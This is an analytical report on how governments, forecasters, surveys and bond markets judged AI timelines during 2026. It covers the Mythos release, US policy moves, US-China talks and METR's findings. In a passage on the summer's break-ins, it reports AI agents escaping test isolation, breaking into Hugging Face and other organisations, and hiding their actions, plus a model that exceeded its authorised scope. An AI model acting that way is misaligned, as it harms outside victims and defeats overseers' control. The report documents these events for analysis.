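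Brussels has technical staff too, with over 140 people in the Commission's AI Office, including more than 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission gave these figures after a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its own rules. He was reacting to news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. These staff can make only limited use of their expertise without access to the model. On 11 May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to its newest model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but they had not yet discussed access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026).

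### Governments that thought AI had stalled

In the spring of 2026, Ball said his sense was that most governments and civil society groups in middle powers, the countries with real influence but no frontier AI companies, still believed that AI was "hitting a wall". He thought the American elites he followed online had largely stopped claiming this. thezvi's *AI #162* reproduces the exchange, which also includes the suggestion that such doubts were more common in Western Europe and the global South than in the rich countries of East Asia.

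This is one well-connected American's impression, and he cited no survey or documents. It doesn't fit von der Leyen's speech a year earlier, in which the head of the European Commission said almost the opposite. Both could be true if leaders repeat bold forecasts while the officials below them plan for something much slower.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has tried to work out the consequences of such doubts. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that countries without frontier models would by default get the risks of AI and few of the benefits. He thinks they can still bargain. American AI companies are short of computing power, so a country could offer to host a large data centre in return for a guarantee that its firms can buy any model sold on the American market. He would rather make such deals with companies than with Washington. Britain had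 signed a technology agreement with the United States, but the Americans later brought food standards into the talks. OpenAI also backed away from a British data centre, citing energy prices and copyright.

The offer is attractive only if the country can build fast, and Leicht thinks 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a big data centre. If officials spend six months deciding that AI hasn't stalled after all and 18 months building, they get their bargaining power after two years. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows in that time by a factor of

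2^(24/4) = 64

A government that waits for certainty could therefore be negotiating over a very different technology from the one it first doubted.

Middle powers could instead build a frontier model themselves. Leicht estimates that this would take about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips and $500 billion over four years. The yearly cost would be less than 0.4% of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He thinks the price would rise by at least $100 billion if they took six months to agree, because chips would be harder to buy and the American companies would be further ahead. Washington could also block sales of the chips, or stop the project's engineers from using American coding tools. The partners could threaten to withhold the Dutch, Japanese and Korean equipment and memory that chipmakers need. But Leicht expects political awareness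 to lag too far behind for any of this to happen, and he prefers the data-centre deals anyway.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, wasn't convinced that dependence would be a disaster. Reed argued that the United States already outmatches most countries in most fields, and those countries do well enough. If American companies use AI to invent better and cheaper products, Europeans can buy them. Leicht largely accepted this for the near term. Discovering a new material a few months earlier matters little if the factory takes two years to build. But he worries about what happens once factories and research move fast enough for small leads to compound. Europeans might then be richer than today but have too little leverage to refuse an American demand for land or a military base.

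Graylin's account of the market suggests another objection. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months and says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use. If that continued, a country that Washington cut off could download a slightly older model and lose little. Leicht expects the gap to widen, perhaps to a year, because followers learn partly by studying models that American companies may stop making available. A finance minister who gives fast progress even a 20% chance might therefore start looking for a data-centre site, while one who thinks AI has stalled has no reason to pay for protection against a wider gap.

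## The return of the near-term view in 2026

The best-known near-term forecasters began 2026 by pushing their dates back. In a model published at the end of December, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By November, Kokotajlo was writing that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Many people in the field also moved toward the near-term view during the year, as did some American politicians. President Trump began to call AI "super intelligence" but refused to slow it down.

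### Claude Mythos Preview

Coding agents changed minds first, mostly among people who write software, such as Andrej Karpathy. Most ministers probably noticed little, because few of them write software.

They had more reason to notice Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April but didn't make it generally available. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. On METR's measure of task length, the model reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tests can reliably measure. Anthropic's best model of the previous November had reached a little over five hours.

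A restricted release is easier for an official to interpret than a benchmark score. To learn much from a score, she has to know what the test measures, whether the model had seen the questions before and how well people do on it. She needs no expertise to notice that a company is turning away paying customers. The flaws were also in software that her own ministry uses. She couldn't have the model examined unless Anthropic agreed, and the European Commission still faced that problem in May.

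Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview for the publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts enormous attention. OpenAI also cited danger when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, then released the whole model nine months later without any disaster. Still, software makers could check Anthropic's claims by looking for each reported flaw in their own code. Mythos Preview was clearly very good at hacking, but the flaws it found were little evidence of how soon AI would be as good at other work.

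In the spring, Dean Ball thought that the Americans whose opinions others tend to follow had accepted that AI was advancing fast, but that they could return to their earlier view. Washington's reaction to GPT-5 the previous year gave him good reason to be cautious.

Early in the summer Trump signed an executive order that lets companies submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, call the order full of loopholes. It is voluntary and exempts open-source models, which many Chinese companies release. The order was still a change for Trump, who had revoked Biden's testing requirements on his first day back in office.

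### The summer's break-ins

In July about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

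Poor isolation explains how the agents got out in these incidents, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in an attack on a real company, or why they tried to hide it. One can still read the incidents as ordinary security failures, in which somebody configured the tests badly, the agents pursued a good score, and better isolation would have stopped them. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gave this reading some support when it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Even on this reading, a company that can't contain its present models may do worse with stronger ones.

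The incidents are weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because an agent that can break into a company's computers may still be far from able to do most of the jobs there.

The AI companies reacted before lawmakers did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused more of its training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Sanger and Volz write that until the second week of September, many lawmakers thought about AI mainly because voters were angry about data centres.

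### The September warnings

By then people inside the industry were asking for a slowdown. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 computer scientists, including AI company employees, called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. They deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned publicly and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that his warning received 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, responded that he put the chance of AI killing humanity in the next decade above 10%.

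On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The plan was very different from the "entente" Amodei had proposed two years earlier. He seems to have changed his mind more about the race to build AI than about when transformative AI will arrive, since his forecasts were already this short in January 2025.

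More than 20 researchers also published a paper that month on how an intelligence explosion might happen. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028 under some tentative extrapolations. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks.

Members of Congress responded immediately to Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Ted Lieu, who had been less sure of such dangers in 2023, renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Cruz's response is the most informative of the three because Sanders and Lieu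 already wanted new laws.

Others thought the alarm was manufactured. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation meant to scare the public and bring in onerous regulation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry. Axios describes a broader suspicion that AI companies are using "fear-based marketing", since they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up.

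The suspicion fits some of the facts. A slowdown agreed in 2026 might keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. But Coxon left before his shares vested, according to NDTV, and OpenAI's pauses held back products it could have sold. Axios also found the companies in a panic because the public already disliked AI, so horror stories were hardly good for business. In the companies' defence, Axios points out that their staff work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. This early access is a real advantage, but it also means senators cannot easily check what the companies tell them.

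### Trump adopts the word

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, and that he was worried about what would happen if America didn't "win AI". Sanger and Volz contrast his answer with the "1 percent doctrine" of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the attacks of September 2001 that the government had to act on even a remote chance of Al Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon. Hubinger's estimate was more than ten times as high as Cheney's threshold. But the doctrine is a mixed precedent, because the same thinking helped take the United States into Iraq over weapons that didn't exist.

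Some of Trump's officials apparently see more need for action than he does. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, spoke of "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives who disliked a proposed policy had called Trump, and that policies had been changed or dropped as a result. An official's silence is therefore weak evidence of what that official believes about AI.

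The new vocabulary is weak evidence too. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) recounts that Trump proposed it to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" could make the technology sound unreal. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that he directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites and policy documents wherever the law allows. The new term therefore covers even simple AI programs, such as one that sorts an agency's mail. The White House said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's statement called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

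In November Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that Americans had just invented SI (superintelligence), and that it was the greatest technological transformation since the industrial revolution. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes the speech at length. Nobody has yet built superintelligence in the usual sense, so he must have meant the systems people already use. He appears to think AI is transformative, but he gave no date for anything more powerful, and nothing in the speech suggests he had one in mind.

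### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Three days earlier he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

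Signing this accord is a poor guide to what someone believes about AI timelines. A sceptic about AGI could sign it because auditors are useful for ordinary software failures, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2027 might sign it if they thought anything stricter would let China win.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a lawyer, not a technologist. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he practised corporate law for two decades and has headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The task force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They are to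 consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It is also expected to examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents. The 120-day deadline suggests no great hurry. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House now sees AI as a security matter as well as a commercial one, a change from 2025, when its advisers measured success by market share.

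### Talking to China

The United States announced the dialogue with China on 25 September, after a summit in Washington, along with a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, who analyzed China's 2017 AI plan, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

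Triolo points out that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese hospital's network and leaves without doing damage. The US government could pass this on only if the company reported it, and officials would then have to decide whether to admit to a rival that an American system had entered the hospital's network.

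Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between America and China would allow. He said America was ahead in AI, but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. This makes agreement on safety difficult, because the trailing side may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind.

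Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. This would go considerably further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview, and China's state news agency published a vaguer remark by Xi. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as calling for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

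The next round of the dialogue was due by November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. In his summit speech, Trump also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. He and Xi can both fear a rogue agent in a power grid without agreeing on, or even discussing, how soon much stronger systems will arrive.

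### New dates in November

Expert opinion changed most sharply after 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation by four of its researchers inside Anthropic. They concluded that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the latest warnings.

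A doubling may not sound dramatic, but it matters a great deal if it feeds on itself. If Anthropic simply stayed at twice the old speed, it would take two and a half years to make what used to be five years' progress. Suppose instead that each old-style year of progress doubled the speed again. The first would take six months, the second three, and all five together

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 11.6 months

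With November 2026 as the starting point, these assumptions give dates in the spring of 2029 and the autumn of 2027. METR's finding about past speed can't settle which date is more accurate, because both projections start with the same doubling.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra's median for transformative AI was still about 2040. Cotra, who now works at METR, has since written that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who once led safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that most people, even in their circle, still think such extreme risks are a few years away.

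The new dates soon reached military readers. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the trade publication Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Experts deserve credit for admitting a serious mistake about timing, but a large error in one forecast is a reason to be less confident in the forecast that replaces it.

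On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explains that he meant AI far beyond the best human minds and wasn't using Trump's term. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from Claude. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang, who had once urged Trump to win "the AI War", now wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", and warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems.

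Like the warnings of 2023, these statements are not fully independent evidence. Several of the forecasters were reacting to the same report, Cotra works for METR, which wrote it, and she and Christiano are married. Outsiders can't properly check the report because Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it said could help competitors. During the project, one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI laboratories, but it can investigate them only if they give it access.

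OpenAI soon published more detailed data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's main one, progress had sped up only slightly, even though many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. This weakens the case for an explosion in 2027. It also weakens the theory that the alarm is marketing, because a company exaggerating its capabilities for publicity would be unlikely to release such a modest figure. The two laboratories may really differ, or tests of this kind may be too rough to measure a speedup well.

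thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the shift was in the right direction but that some people were taking it too far. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and disagreed with the AI Futures Project, which put it higher. He also complained that people should have revised their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. There is something to this. But a company's account of its own speed is easy to discount, and METR's researchers had at least gone to look. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had found in October that most forecasters were too slow about the previous 18 months, which is another reason to think some correction was due.

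### The midterm elections

On 3 November, two days before METR's report, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, by an Associated Press count cited in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

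Those figures don't show that voters expect superintelligence. The poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills, and the time children spend with chatbots. All of these issues would matter to voters even if AI stopped improving.

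Some of the election's winners hold something like the near-term view. The day after the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the Democrats' first priority should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus agreed. Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

### What governments have done

The change in what people said had produced very little binding federal law by late November. Congress had passed no general safety law for the most advanced models, although members had drafted several. House Democratic committee leaders had asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, but could not compel them while Republicans controlled the committees. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits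 before release. One draft bill would let people sue developers when an AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Most of the rules that already bind companies come from states such as California and New York.

The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, but it will need Republican votes to pass most bills. An early count by WilmerHale gave Democrats 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would therefore need at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to pass a pause that Trump opposed. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, narrower bills on children's safety and chip exports have the best chance of passing.

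Federal spending on defence against AI incidents doesn't show much urgency either. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent budget and staff cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency as AI-enabled attacks increase. They will probably also question staff changes at the former AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

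Trump's refusal to slow AI development is consistent with believing that superintelligence is near. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected it within the decade and wanted America to go faster. But he also wanted tight security at AI laboratories and strict chip controls to protect America's lead. An administration that shared his timeline would have strong reason to adopt both measures.

The administration's record on chip sales to China is mixed. Bessent said in November that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over the controls. Huang, who had lobbied Trump for more sales, had by then resigned from Nvidia. But the Commerce Department has approved chip sales to China, and Democrats are investigating those approvals amid reports that the department paused an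 inquiry into suspected smuggling.

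## What surveys, markets and past forecasts show

The people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 are a small group, and many of them know one another. Larger groups of researchers, forecasters and officials have also given dates, and bond prices offer a little evidence of what investors expect. Most of these groups expect AGI later than people in San Francisco do, though their dates differ by decades. Some older forecasts have reached their deadlines, so we can check who was right.

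### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks people who have published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results.

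| Survey | Researchers analysed | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

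For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate is a problem only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups responded at similar rates. It couldn't check whether people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to reply. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published and predate coding agents that worked well, so the same researchers would probably give an earlier date today.

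The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2042) and occupations (2098) is hard to make sense of. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, little would stop them from automating every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording probably contribute. Someone could quote either date to a minister from the same survey, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

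The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

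Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, give much earlier dates for the first general AI system. In 2020 they expected it to take decades. By the end of 2024 their median was about 2031. In July 2026, after another year and a half of rapid progress, the median of about 1,900 forecasters was slightly later, at October 2032.

### How 2032, 2042 and 2050 can coexist

The Metaculus question describes a system that can pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. FRI's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, falling short in a single occupation could delay AGI by years.

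But differences in definition can't explain the whole gap. AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier than FRI's, even though AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, which should make its date later.

Part of that difference comes from what the respondents had to assume. FRI's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance that it will exist by 2050:

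0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Without the assumption, the experts' 50% date would therefore be later than 2050. AI Impacts instead asks people to assume that science will continue "without major negative disruption" (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). A researcher who fears a war over Taiwan has to ignore that risk when answering, so she gives an earlier date than she actually expects.

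Survey results also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier laboratories. The differences between groups can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. The median among researchers had been 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, from which the question was adapted. The slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are plainly not typical.

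The wording of FRI's questions is also a problem. FRI asks whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, but that agreement could come years after a sensible observer would have said so. It also asked what percentage of panellists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, pointed out that the answers may not be probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow might still expect only 60% of a divided panel to say so.

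Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet more than half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to be strong evidence about dates, but it suggests that once AGI exists, people will still disagree about when it arrived.

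### What American officials expect

On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, released a survey of people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 complete responses, collected between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

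These officials' dates were close to those on Metaculus. About 63% of them expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. These percentages are shares of officials, not the probabilities they gave to AGI by those dates. An official who thought AGI by 2032 was 51% likely would count the same as one who felt certain.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the agreement with professional forecasters as a sign that very different groups can see the same leap in capability. A simpler explanation is that many of the respondents had probably read those forecasts, since more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents worried about how much the government depends on the industry's expertise. Agreement between officials and the people who brief them is fairly weak evidence that either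 group is right.

The sample is also unlikely to represent American officials as a whole. The summary of results gives no response rate, and officials who expect little from AI may have been less willing to answer more than 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, but FRI researchers were among its authors, which should reassure people who worry about slanted questions. The results are good evidence that many security specialists who deal with AI believe in short timelines, but they can't show how common the belief is at the Treasury or the Department of Education.

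Of the respondents, 87% gave at least a 10% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four gave a double-digit probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Among those who gave both their estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

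None of this shows when they expect AGI. An official might think AGI is thirty years away and still expect some agent to escape control much sooner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably escaped control already. The public learned of that attack only after the survey had closed, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months.

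There is very little else to compare these answers with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) described empirical research on the views of national security officials as limited. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers a larger study in which MIT researchers questioned 272 experts, some from government, about risks rather than timelines. No comparable survey of legislators' timelines seems to exist, so most claims about what Congress or a parliament believes rest on speeches and interviews.

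### Months of argument, and few changed minds

In 2022 FRI tried to find out whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for a tournament that lasted from June to October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then explained them to teammates, and later read the arguments of other teams. FRI offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

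The AI experts and superforecasters barely converged, even after months in which each side could read the other's best arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

FRI later scored the forecasts that had come due by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, both had forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

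The experts came closer on this question, but FRI found no clear relation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on extinction. Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks therefore don't show whose view of 2100 to trust. The finding also suggests that officials who wait for the experts to agree may wait a very long time. Several security officials in the IST survey had changed their minds within months, apparently because of what new models could do.

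### What bond prices reveal

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so their behaviour might reflect their beliefs more honestly than survey answers do. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for signs of these beliefs in US government bond prices.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today. So do people who think they may be dead by then. If either belief spreads, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard approximation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

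r ≈ ρ + d + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, d is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growth and doom both push r up.

Andrews and Farboodi compared bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tested the results against dates chosen at random within the same years. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

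Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if forecasters moved their date for general AI closer, and as bad news if forecasters pushed it back. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. The pattern held when they dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

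Investors therefore do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, the formula implies that an average release made them expect either slower growth or less chance of an extreme outcome. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that expected growth fell by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by about 0.098 points. Either fall alone would explain the same change in yields, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

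It would be odd if news of faster AI progress made investors think AI would matter less, and other economists have suggested different reasons why bond yields might fall. If AI mostly enriches people who own shares, everyone else may expect to be poorer and save more. Wealthy owners also tend to save much of what they gain, which raises demand for safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that falling yields can be consistent with optimism about AI. In Kung's account, an AI boom would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept less interest.

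*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Daniel Björkegren, compares how yields moved around releases of closed models, which a company keeps to itself, and open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. This difference is hard to explain by AI's growing capability alone, and fits better with the idea that investors care about who will collect the profits.

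Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarised an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer releases, with the single word "No". By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors may take the possibility seriously. The direction of the result was the same, but its interpretation had changed. The study is fairly good evidence that new models affect long-term expectations, but nobody can infer from it a date for AGI, or even whether investors expect a boom.

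### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, would count this forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, no AI can do virtually all AI research without human help, do most remote office work, or run a company's remote scientific research. In the autumn of 2025 Redwood gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

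If Anthropic meant about 50%, as Redwood assumes, one failure wouldn't say very much about its judgement. Redwood gave failure a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%, so a failure would favour Redwood by

0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9

Anthropic's forecast was bold. If it came true, the result would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one, and Anthropic would deserve a lot of credit.

| Claim | When | Result by late November 2026 |
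|---|---|---|
| Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Wrong about capability, since scores rose sharply for years. His complaint about unreliability has held up better. |
| Superforecasters and experts: Olympiad gold in 2035 or 2030 | 2022 | Too late by ten and five years |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Late 2024 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
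| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | March 2025 | Missed. Anthropic reported over 80% of its own merged code in May 2026. |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | March 2025 | Open |
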